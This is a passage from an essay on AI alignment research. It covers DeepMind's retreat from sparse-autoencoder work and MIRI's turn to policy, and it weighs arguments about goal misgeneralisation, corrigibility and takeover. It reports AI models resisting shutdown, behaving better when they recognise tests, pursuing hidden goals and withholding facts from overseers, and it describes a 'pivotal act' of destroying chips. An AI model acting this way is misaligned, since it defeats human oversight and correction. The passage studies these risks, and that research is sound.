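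*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how Kantamneni and Engels were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished when they tried hard to find a strong competing method. Autoencoders seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but only because the researchers had compared the methods by their best test scores. They couldn't reliably tell in advance which method would do better. They also thought that only autoencoder features could expose accidental clues in a dataset, until Nanda suggested checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe, which also worked.

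The clearest case involved probes that used the whole prompt. The first probes used only the activations at the last word or word fragment. When the researchers let the autoencoder probe use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the proportion of comparisons it won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the activations at the end. When the researchers built an ordinary probe that also used the whole prompt, the proportion fell to 8.7%.

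They wrote that this was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!" People who hope for a result are tempted to stop checking once they have it. These researchers kept strengthening the methods they compared SAEs with, which makes their negative finding more credible.

One reader objected that even an ideal autoencoder might do worse in this comparison. The researchers had used the same layer of the model for every task, although the best layer probably varies. Some concepts may also be built from more features than the autoencoder probe could use, whereas an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. Someone who replied agreed that the choice of layer could favour ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. They also agreed that the results matter little to anyone who wants to use autoencoders only to discover features that nobody has thought to look for.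 That seems right, and it was the main reason other researchers could accept the results and keep working on autoencoders.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that their result was "disheartening but not enough to pivot". They considered it alongside the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and other failed attempts to use autoencoders, both to make models forget dangerous knowledge and to steer their behaviour. The autoencoders also had known defects, such as weak activations that made no sense to people. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task on which they clearly beat the alternatives.

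That is a failure argument of moderate strength, based on experiments. Its conclusion is that sparse autoencoders are unlikely to transform interpretability soon and may never do so. No single result would be very surprising even if sparse autoencoders were useful for other tasks. But as the worked example showed, several weak pieces of evidence can justify a switch if they are reasonably independent, and these came from different tasks and partly from different groups.

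The team responded by giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". It kept them as a tool, having found them helpful for spotting faults in datasets, and said it was not committing to giving them up. It thought the field had probably invested too much in them, but not that they were useless or that nobody should work on them. It might return to the research if someone made progress on their central defects or it found an especially promising question. In the meantime it planned to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between models.

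Changing course was easier for DeepMind's researchers than it would be for ARC. They could use the same skills on the new projects, and linear probes already did the practical job with very little compute. DeepMind didn't have to delay a product either. The team's stated reasons are fairly trustworthy, because it wrote them down at the time and had to admit that a year of its own work had been less useful than it hoped.

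By the end of November 2025, the change extended well beyond sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, favour those where its members had an advantage over other researchers, and measure progress on proxy tasks. Researchers can test a proxy task on today's models, and solving it would be a sign of progress on the real goal.

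In one of the team's examples, a model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they needed no autoencoder or other special tool.

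The team thought it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024. It had tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, without knowing how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. It thought it had learned much more from the practical tests. But it also gave reasons for the wider change that were unrelated to autoencoders, including the rapid progress of AI, which had created new behaviours to study. It couldn't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered his most ambitious hope for the field "probably dead". The measurements explain the retreat from autoencoders well but only partly explain the new agenda.

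### Looking for features that researchers had planted

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an autoencoder against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They used 3,200 random directions as the features and added about 20 of them together to make each activation, a list of 100 numbers. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features to find and the correct average number to use for each activation.

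In the easier version, every feature was equally common. TopK, an autoencoder design that activates a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. The other three designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they appear to be in real models. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

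This came too late to influence DeepMind's decision, but it helps explain why the team learned so little from reconstruction scores in 2024. The bias towards common features is also a problem for safety work, since a feature for planning to deceive someone would presumably be rare. TopK's success in the easier version suggests that part of the failure comes from particular designs and can be fixed. But a better design may not be enough for practical tasks, since Kantamneni and colleagues were already using TopK autoencoders when they repeated their core experiments on Llama.

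In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations but fixed some of their parts at random values, or allowed them to move only slightly from where they started. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned a model's real features, these crippled versions should do much worse. They did almost as well:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
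|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How easily a language model can describe the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to what the model says | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling all three versions "random" is a little too strong, because one allowed each direction to turn until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length is new, so this version could still learn something real. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good scores on these tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, which is a narrower claim than that it has found none.

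### Why Anthropic carried on

Anthropic's researchers knew about the difficulties but kept working with sparse autoencoders and related tools, partly because they had a better result. They had tested probes for misuse of biology, a task close to DeepMind's, and found that autoencoder features had a slight advantage when the probe used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues got little benefit from using the highest values, perhaps because in their model the evidence of harmful intent is concentrated at the end of the user's message, whereas clues about biology may be spread throughout. Smith and colleagues also noted that, in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, this method had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes with access to the whole prompt.

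Anthropic also wanted to use the tools for different purposes. Someone who knows they are looking for harmful requests can collect examples and train a linear probe, but that doesn't help if they don't know what is wrong with a model. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told about the goal tried to identify it. Autoencoder features helped with this, and DeepMind's team agreed that such discoveries were what the tools were good for. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, finds practical tasks useful for confirming a discovery but not much help in making one.

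His colleague Sam Marks argued that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that even from perfect features. He preferred tasks for which nobody can collect the right examples. For example, a program might learn to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It may then rely on gender, and ordinary training can't correct this without biographies of male nurses. But a person can look through the program's features and switch off those that respond to gender.

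Marks had done this successfully without needing the autoencoder to recover every feature. He held that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete understanding should be useful already. DeepMind's evidence was much more damaging to the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts than to Marks's approach. Marks acknowledged, though, that a simple method of deleting words also did well on the biographies, which made the task less impressive than it had seemed.

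Anthropic also found that autoencoders did no better than a simple method when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. The simple method was to identify a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtract it. When Lindsey's team did this, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's experience to argue for DeepMind's new approach in a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

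## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: ending its own programme and arguing that others will fail

DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders after experiments that outsiders could read and partly repeat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, gave up its main research programme in 2020 without publishing a test, a proof or a counterexample. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then argued publicly and much more forcefully that other people's plans would fail too.

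### An early reversal

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky first looked into how to make such a system friendly, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment instead.

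The basic objection to his old view is that skill at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. A chess program that searches for the quickest win can search just as well for the quickest loss if its programmer changes one sign in the code.

Few organisations have changed course so completely because of an argument. But Yudkowsky found the flaw himself and had a large say in what the institute did next, so he didn't have to check a stranger's reasoning or persuade a distant manager. The institute's account was also written two decades later and may make the events seem more orderly than they were.

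### The programme that began in 2017

The institute tried several strategies after that, including, from 2013, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In 2017 it started a programme that involved more engineering. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a system's weights, and nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI wanted to build AI on a different foundation, so that people could see how a system was thinking and direct it towards a goal they chose.

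In December 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in a statement published by the institute (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He still had some hope for the theory.

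Part of the reason was that the research seemed too slow to finish in time. Suppose a town expects a flood in 15 years, and its builders have finished a tenth of a dam in three. At that rate the dam will take 30 years, so the town should look for another defence even if the design is sound. Soares reasoned similarly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The experience of the people doing the work is decent evidence that an approach probably won't succeed in time. But this kind of argument doesn't show which step fails, so it is closer to a well-informed vague doubt than to a failure argument.

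Lakatos would have expected the researchers to keep their programme until a better rival appeared, but they ended it without one. The institute said it was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 programme, and others explored new ideas.

Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. The pandemic may have affected the timing. In March 2020 many of the researchers had moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that this led to quicker feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was leaving the 2017 programme. MIRI didn't credit any outside critic in its statement.

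Outsiders can't check whether the decision was right, because MIRI kept most of the work secret by default and described its published papers as unrepresentative. Soares's uncertainty about why the work failed therefore matters to anyone considering a similar attempt. Another team might succeed with the same theory if MIRI executed it poorly, but nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was flawed. Barnes and Christiano also stopped without a solution, but other researchers could build on the examples they had published.

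### From research to policy

During 2021 and 2022 the institute looked for new plans, supported what remained of its older research, and explained publicly why it thought the outlook was so bad. In 2023 it made policy and communication its priorities, a change its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in early 2024. It now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It kept a research team but expected research to matter less than policy and communication.

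The institute gave two reasons: its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had fallen further, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than the institute expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon, who was there, wrote that he and his colleagues would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

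MIRI still considered its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but it switched to them because every other plan it knew of looked even worse. A team has to make the same comparison in the worked example. One staff member dissented in the announcement, believing that MIRI was better at research than at politics, and that technical arguments aimed at officials and laboratory decision-makers would achieve more over the next few years than a campaign for regulation.

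### Three arguments from the list of lethalities

Yudkowsky set out his case against existing plans in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of 43 numbered points. He argued that nobody was on course to solve alignment in time, even by a very low standard. He said he would accept a powerful AI that did a useful job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not claim that alignment is impossible, and thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

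One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's central arguments is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that kills everyone. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but their conclusions must also hold for a system able to take over, which they can't safely test beforehand.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares compared this to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power. His neighbours can still beat him up, so the trial is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Even an excellent theory may fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions for two centuries, but someone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at near light speed would miss.

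This argument is strong and very clear, and its evidence is analogy and general experience of engineering. Its weak point is the claim that the safe experiments teach little. One reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who learned from flying gliders that much of the accepted aerodynamic data was wrong, and only then learned how to steer. Building something can therefore be the best way to learn how to control it, although after a glider crash other people are still alive to try again.

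A second argument is that training a system towards a goal doesn't make it want that goal. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected human ancestors purely for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting food, sex and friendship, and invented contraception once they were clever enough. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition from May 2025, keeps his explanation of why a system's abilities should survive a change of circumstances better than its goals do. Training corrects false beliefs about the world because they cause mistakes, but a wrong goal may cause none until circumstances change.

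Suppose developers train a robot to load red boxes onto a lorry, and every red box in the training warehouse is heavy. A robot whose goal is to load heavy boxes scores exactly as well as one whose goal is to load red ones. If the first robot misjudges how slippery the floor is and drops a box, training corrects that error, but nothing corrects its goal. In a new warehouse where the red boxes are light and the blue ones are heavy, it will skilfully load the blue ones.

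The mechanism is easy to follow and could occur. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that it will occur in the first powerful AI systems and that the resulting goals will be lethal. He relies on theoretical reasoning and one historical case, evolution. He admits that this is a single data point, but gives it great weight because evolution is the only process so far to have produced a general intelligence.

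The alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected that this is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and reward system, and each person then acquired goals by learning during life. Pope thought that training an AI is much more like this learning than like evolution. People who grow up in very different circumstances, even those born blind, usually end up with recognisably human values, so the process can't be very delicate.

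Another participant answered that people share much the same reward system, which evolution took a very long time to find, and that AI developers would have to find an equivalent. Pope replied that they could, for example, train a model of human judgements and use that as the equivalent. A third participant pointed out that modern people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did, so their behaviour carried over to new conditions fairly well even if they no longer maximise their number of descendants. Each analogy supports a different forecast, and choosing between them requires judging which features of evolution matter.

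The third argument concerns corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or switch off a system. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The obvious remedy is to give the machine some credit for being switched off, but the amount is hard to choose. Suppose it values finishing the coffee at 10:

- If being switched off is worth 8, it gains 2 by guarding the switch.
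- If being switched off is worth 12, it gains 2 by getting somebody to press the switch.
- If being switched off is worth exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere, but also none to keep the switch working, and it may cut the wire if the wire is in its way.

The third setting also stops working as soon as the value of the coffee changes. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and did not find one. This argument has the best evidence of the three, because anyone can check the simple version and specialists had tried to solve the general problem. But the failed search doesn't prove that no such formula exists, and the difficulty is worst for a system that pursues a single measure of value as far as it can. The argument doesn't settle whether future AI systems must be like that.

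### Soares's review of other people's plans

Soares was most worried that an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields and its good behaviour wouldn't. He described this "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he also said he was pessimistic because almost nobody worked on the parts of alignment that seemed most central to him, not because he thought alignment extraordinarily hard. He then asked whether each of about a dozen plans, most of them listed under researchers' names, dealt with this problem.

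| Plan | Soares's objection |
|---|---|
| Train AI systems to be truthful (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Nobody can make a system keep any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, even one as simple as producing diamonds |
| Train a reporter to reveal what a model knows (the Alignment Research Center) | The model may develop concepts that the reporter can't translate, just when they start to matter |
| Divide the work among narrow AI services (Eric Drexler) | The services will be too weak to help, or one of them will contain the whole problem |
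| Understand the inside of models (Neel Nanda) | Worth doing, but it would have to succeed far beyond what researchers seem to be aiming for |
| Get companies to cooperate and not cut corners (Andrew Critch) | Politically out of reach, and the technical problem would remain |
| Find concepts that any mind would share (John Wentworth) | This does attack the real problem, but it probably won't succeed |

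To illustrate the second objection, Soares imagined scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. For millions of years, the scientists get better at reading what an animal sees. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' instruments can no longer interpret its thoughts.

Most of these objections are that a plan leaves out the hardest part. They are serious if that part exists, but Soares said he was offering a window into his thinking and wasn't trying to argue for his whole view. He wrote most of the review as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he showed few of these conversations to the real researchers because earlier attempts to do so had taken too long.

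Several of the researchers he criticised said he had misdescribed their work. Stuart Armstrong said that having a system ask people about unclear cases was only a minor part of his research. A contributor to the truthfulness proposal had never meant it as a plan for solving the central problems of alignment. Wentworth corrected the description of how he spent his time. These errors gave the researchers an easy reason to set the criticism aside, even where the objection might still have applied under a more accurate description.

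The Alignment Research Center's response is the most instructive, because Christiano and his colleagues routinely dropped an algorithm after one plausible story of how it would fail. Christiano replied that he did not yet see the sharp left turn as such a story. He would have agreed with Soares if they had examined a range of plausible approaches together and found that the same difficulty defeated each one. But he found Soares's arguments too vague to engage with, and added that Soares could fairly say the same about the centre's hopes for a solution.

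Wentworth asked what happens if the hardest part of the job is making the problem concrete, since a researcher who works only on problems that are already concrete would then automatically fail. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant only that people could discuss examples and say where a particular plan would go wrong, not that the problem had a mathematical definition. Wentworth said that he basically accepted this.

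Soares's central argument was therefore unclear even to experts who wanted to understand it. One reader who didn't expect a sharp left turn, but wanted to know whether to, said it was hard to see why Soares and Yudkowsky found it so likely. Soares also did not expect researchers to see much more warning evidence than they already had, so they could not sensibly wait for an experiment to confirm his view. He may be right about that, but he is asking people to abandon their work based on a judgement they can't test.

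### What DeepMind's team and Christiano accepted

Later in 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team said anonymously how far they agreed with each point on Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports wide agreement on some of the most alarming points. The eight largely accepted that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could easily take over, that training doesn't reliably instil the intended goal, and that corrigibility conflicts with the single-minded pursuit of an outcome.

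They were much less willing to accept Yudkowsky's conclusions from these points. Several mostly agreed about the first critical try but called the point misleading, and one noted that it is true by definition if "dangerous" means that a failure kills everyone. On corrigibility, one person thought developers could avoid building systems that pursue outcomes so single-mindedly. The team split over whether abilities outrun alignment, and over whether many problems would appear only in very capable systems. One member expected to see the problems demonstrated earlier.

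The strongest disagreement was about the "pivotal act". Yudkowsky held that the first group with a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration was an AI that destroys all the specialised chips used to train AI systems. He dismissed many alignment proposals because he thought they couldn't make a system that powerful safe. Most of the DeepMind respondents who commented rejected this view, and thought that regulation, cooperation between companies or help from more limited AI might end the danger instead. If they are right, a plan can be useful without making such a powerful system safe, and many of his objections become much weaker. In the 2025 edition of the list, the term is "pivotal use" but the argument is the same.

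The team noticed that giving each point a single score in its exercise hid the real dispute, because people often agreed with a point as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. Counting how many experts accept an argument's premises can hide the same kind of disagreement.

Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), also begins with substantial agreement. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that dangerous systems could arrive soon without a clear alarm, and that governments might respond badly even if everyone saw the risk. He accepted that researchers had to succeed on the first critical try, but not that they would be unable to learn much from experiments before it. He thought they would see many smaller failures first and could study them. He also expected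 AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has a milder view. He told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophically wrong goals arise by default. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible enough to deserve a significant effort, which was sufficient reason to do his work. Christiano and Shah disagree about how bad the situation is, but both could justify working on alignment without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion, and it gave them no reason to stop.

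### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience. The book argues that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This claim is worded more strongly than the list's opening disclaimers, although it is still conditional on "current techniques". The book also recommends that governments stop the work by international agreement, so readers can act on its argument without a better alignment method.

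Part of the dispute has been over what the condition excludes. In one exchange, a participant described a plan that seemed to use existing methods but differed from what the companies intended to do. A supporter of the book suggested that "current techniques" could mean the companies' actual plans, in which case the participant's plan would not refute the title. The supporter still moved from thinking the title literally true to thinking it basically reasonable, and admitted that this was a less comfortable position.

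Another reader saw three separate arguments in the book, any of which would be enough to support its conclusion. One is that no alignment plan works even on paper, and another is that people would fail to carry out even a plan that did. A critic who answers only the first hasn't refuted the book. The case is also harder to check because few people can judge both the first argument, which is about mathematics and engineering, and the second, which is about how institutions behave under pressure.

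### Whether anyone changed course

None of the researchers who took part in these exchanges said that they had dropped or replaced a plan because of the list, the review or the book. DeepMind's team did draw up possible implications for its work, proposing to study ways for companies to cooperate, to limit how single-mindedly AI systems pursue outcomes, and to monitor their abilities better. It also proposed to expand its research on interpretability and process-based feedback, which means rewarding a system for how it reasons and not only for its results. These proposals all added to the team's existing work or continued it. The team's later move away from sparse autoencoders followed its own measurements.

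Christiano's centre kept working on eliciting latent knowledge. Richard Ngo, whose optimism Soares had caricatured in the review, thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that Soares's view was right, but he had already written a similar list of research directions that would probably fail if the problem turned out to be hard. A few readers changed their opinion, saying that the review had helped them see the sharp left turn as a real difficulty.

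Yudkowsky evidently saw no great improvement either. The 2025 edition of his list, published three years after the first, still contains the verdict that the field "is not making real progress".

The clearest change of course was at MIRI. By 2023 its leaders believed that technical work would probably not succeed in time, and they moved most of their effort to persuading governments and the public. Their own general arguments probably contributed to this more than any outside criticism did, though their research programme had also failed and the new audience was unexpectedly receptive. That audience was less able than DeepMind's researchers to check a claim about gradient descent, but had much less invested in a particular research plan.

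### Two explanations for the limited effect

The simplest explanation is that the arguments are wrong, or at least that nobody has shown them to be right. The most alarming steps depend on an analogy with evolution, a sudden jump in ability that many researchers don't expect, and the need for a pivotal act. A researcher who gives Soares's view a 20% chance can reasonably keep working on a plan that would help in the other 80% of cases. One reader of the review made almost the same argument, saying they wanted to solve alignment in the circumstances that seemed likely.

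The alternative explanation is that researchers prefer problems on which they can make progress. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that almost everyone in AI safety had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. Wentworth developed the idea in a 2024 postmortem on the field, comparing alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.

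In Wentworth's account, this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Newcomers who work on the hardest problems usually make no progress, so they leave or drift towards easier ones. Those who choose easier problems produce results that bring them jobs, money and students, and the students learn to work on similar problems. He thought most newcomers lacked the technical background for the hard problems, and wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate.

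The process he describes is plausible, and academics in many fields will recognise it. But his evidence is mainly his own observation of the field, and he isn't neutral, since his research was one of the few directions Soares praised. The same pattern would appear if Soares were mistaken, because people who don't believe in the sharp left turn will work on problems they can measure, just as people who are avoiding it would.

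DeepMind's responses fit both explanations. The eight researchers accepted many of the premises and then proposed to do more of what they were already doing, as Wentworth would predict. But they also gave specific reasons for rejecting the conclusions, based on the arguments rather than on what is convenient to study. Separating the two explanations would require finding researchers who fully accept the conclusion and still carry on with a plan it rules out.

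The critics also had little alternative to offer. Soares said he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. He guessed that even the lines of theoretical research he favoured would take a century at the pace of the past decade. MIRI funded, or offered to fund, most of the researchers whose work he thought relevant and original, so a lack of money was not the only obstacle. He argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that better understanding of AI systems would make them more capable before it made them safe, and that officials would be unable to tell a real solution from a fake one. He concluded that humanity should "stop entirely" and look for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. An engineer at an AI company can't adopt that as a research agenda, and can act on it only by resigning or campaigning for a halt.

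People persuaded by the arguments may be hard to find among alignment researchers. Someone who decides that technical alignment won't work in time has a good reason to move into policy, as most of MIRI's effort did, or never to enter the field. Most of those who remain will be people who found the arguments unconvincing, so counting the plans researchers have dropped probably understates how many people the arguments have persuaded.

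## Interviews with 97 AI researchers: how often hearing an argument changes beliefs and work

Alignment researchers already think the problem deserves their time, so their replies to Yudkowsky and Soares are poor evidence of how such arguments affect anyone else. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, explained two of the basic arguments to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. About five months later, Gates asked most of them whether the conversation had made any difference.

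According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were young academics. Their average age was about 31, and 38 were doctoral students. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

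### What the researchers heard

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs, then described an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates pointed out that researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates then asked the interviewees to judge the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

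In the second argument, the AI executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Like MIRI's coffee-fetching machine, it then has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. If it needs people's approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse.

Both arguments include a clear mechanism for failure and rest on an imagined case. But neither was about anything the interviewees were doing. Minsky and Papert told perceptron researchers that their own machines wouldn't work, whereas someone who studies image recognition could accept everything Gates said and conclude that other people should deal with the problem.

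### How many accepted the arguments

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point in the conversation. That figure is generous, because Gates's team counted anyone who ever said so. Since 58 people called the argument invalid at some point, at least 18 must have said both, and at most 37 called it valid without also calling it invalid. Responses to the second argument were similar, with 55 of 91 people calling it valid at some point and at least 15 of those 55 also calling it invalid.

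Many of the interviewees were probably thinking aloud about a question they had never considered. Thirty people said that the kind of AI Gates described would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. The team checked four of those nine conversations and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that these four people changed their minds while talking.

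Thirty of the 55 people who called the first argument valid had not heard of AI alignment before. Researchers can evidently follow the argument the first time they hear it, so a lack of clarity wasn't the main obstacle. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, which counts against the idea that the arguments appeal only to weaker researchers. But the team compared so many pairs of variables that some correlations would have appeared by chance.

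Those who disagreed often said that engineers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI, or would catch faults in testing before releasing a system. Others thought that designers would not give a system a goal that led to such behaviour, that alignment didn't have to be perfect, or that people have alignment problems too. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is meant to rebut the reply about testing, but an hour's conversation may not have left time to discuss it.

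### Who was willing to work on the problem

Gates recorded answers from 55 people on whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three were already doing it. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

People who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, or weren't at the forefront of such research. They also said they would need to see examples of these risks in current systems. In early 2022, researchers had examples of programs that exploited badly designed scoring rules in video games, but not of an AI executive that withheld facts from a memo.

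People who accepted the argument were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment as people who didn't. Fifty people gave an opinion on the first argument and also said whether they would work on alignment. Of the 37 who called the argument valid, 12 (32%) were interested or already working on it. Of the 13 who didn't, four (31%) were interested. The comparison is biased because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, to avoid annoying them. The 13 were therefore probably friendlier to the subject than most people who disagreed.

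Beliefs did matter in one respect, because nobody who thought human-level AI would never arrive was interested in working on alignment. Gates concluded that the others seemed to be asking themselves whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing research. For example, a doctoral student who has spent three years on software that finds tumours in X-rays may agree that a superhuman executive would be dangerous, but her funding, her supervisor and her half-written thesis are all tied to tumour detection. In terms of the worked example, her alternative is very poor until somebody offers her an alignment project that uses what she knows about images.

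### The answers five months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, partly to ask permission to share their interview transcripts. The other 11 had given permission before their interviews, so they didn't receive the email. Gates also asked the 86 two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work.

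Eighty-two people replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action. The table groups the 82 by what they had said in the interview. "Everyone else" includes a few people who had given no opinion.

| Opinion in the interview | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|
| Called the first argument valid | 21 of 47 (45%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
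| Everyone else | 21 of 35 (60%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Called the second argument valid | 25 of 46 (54%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

People who had not accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs than people who had. A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement, because the email didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed. Someone who became more confident that alignment is a distraction could truthfully answer yes. The share of people the conversation persuaded could therefore be a good deal lower than the 51% who reported a lasting effect.

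People who agreed with one of the arguments were more likely to report new actions than those who did not, but the reverse was true for the other argument. If accepting an argument led people to act on it, those who agreed should have acted more in both cases. Only 12 people reported any action, so the differences could easily be chance.

None of the 13 people who had expressed an interest in alignment work reported a new action. Eleven of them answered the question about new actions, and if each had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, all 11 would answer no about one time in six, so this may be chance. But all 12 people who did report an action had either told Gates that they wouldn't work on alignment or given no answer about whether they would. An organiser who followed up only with people who had expressed interest would have missed all 12.

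The question didn't define "new actions", so it isn't clear what the 12 did. One might have started a project, and another might have mentioned the interview to a colleague, which isn't a change of course. The proportion who changed course was therefore probably well below 15%.

### How far to trust the figures

Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference authors invited had replied, and thought those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who wanted to help or wanted the payment. The invitation mentioned the risks and benefits of AI but not AI safety, so concern about safety wasn't what led them to volunteer. Although the invitations went to a random sample of authors, the low response rate means those who replied were not a random sample.

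Gates was also selective in asking people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so, especially if they were frustrated. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes. If the other 39 would all have said no, the proportion across all 97 would be 25%.

One person sorted most of the answers into categories such as "valid" and "invalid". Gates corrected some of the sorting but didn't check all of it. The sorting was not blind, so whoever interpreted an ambiguous remark knew the rest of the conversation. These interpretations could affect the results, because many people said both that an argument was valid and that it wasn't.

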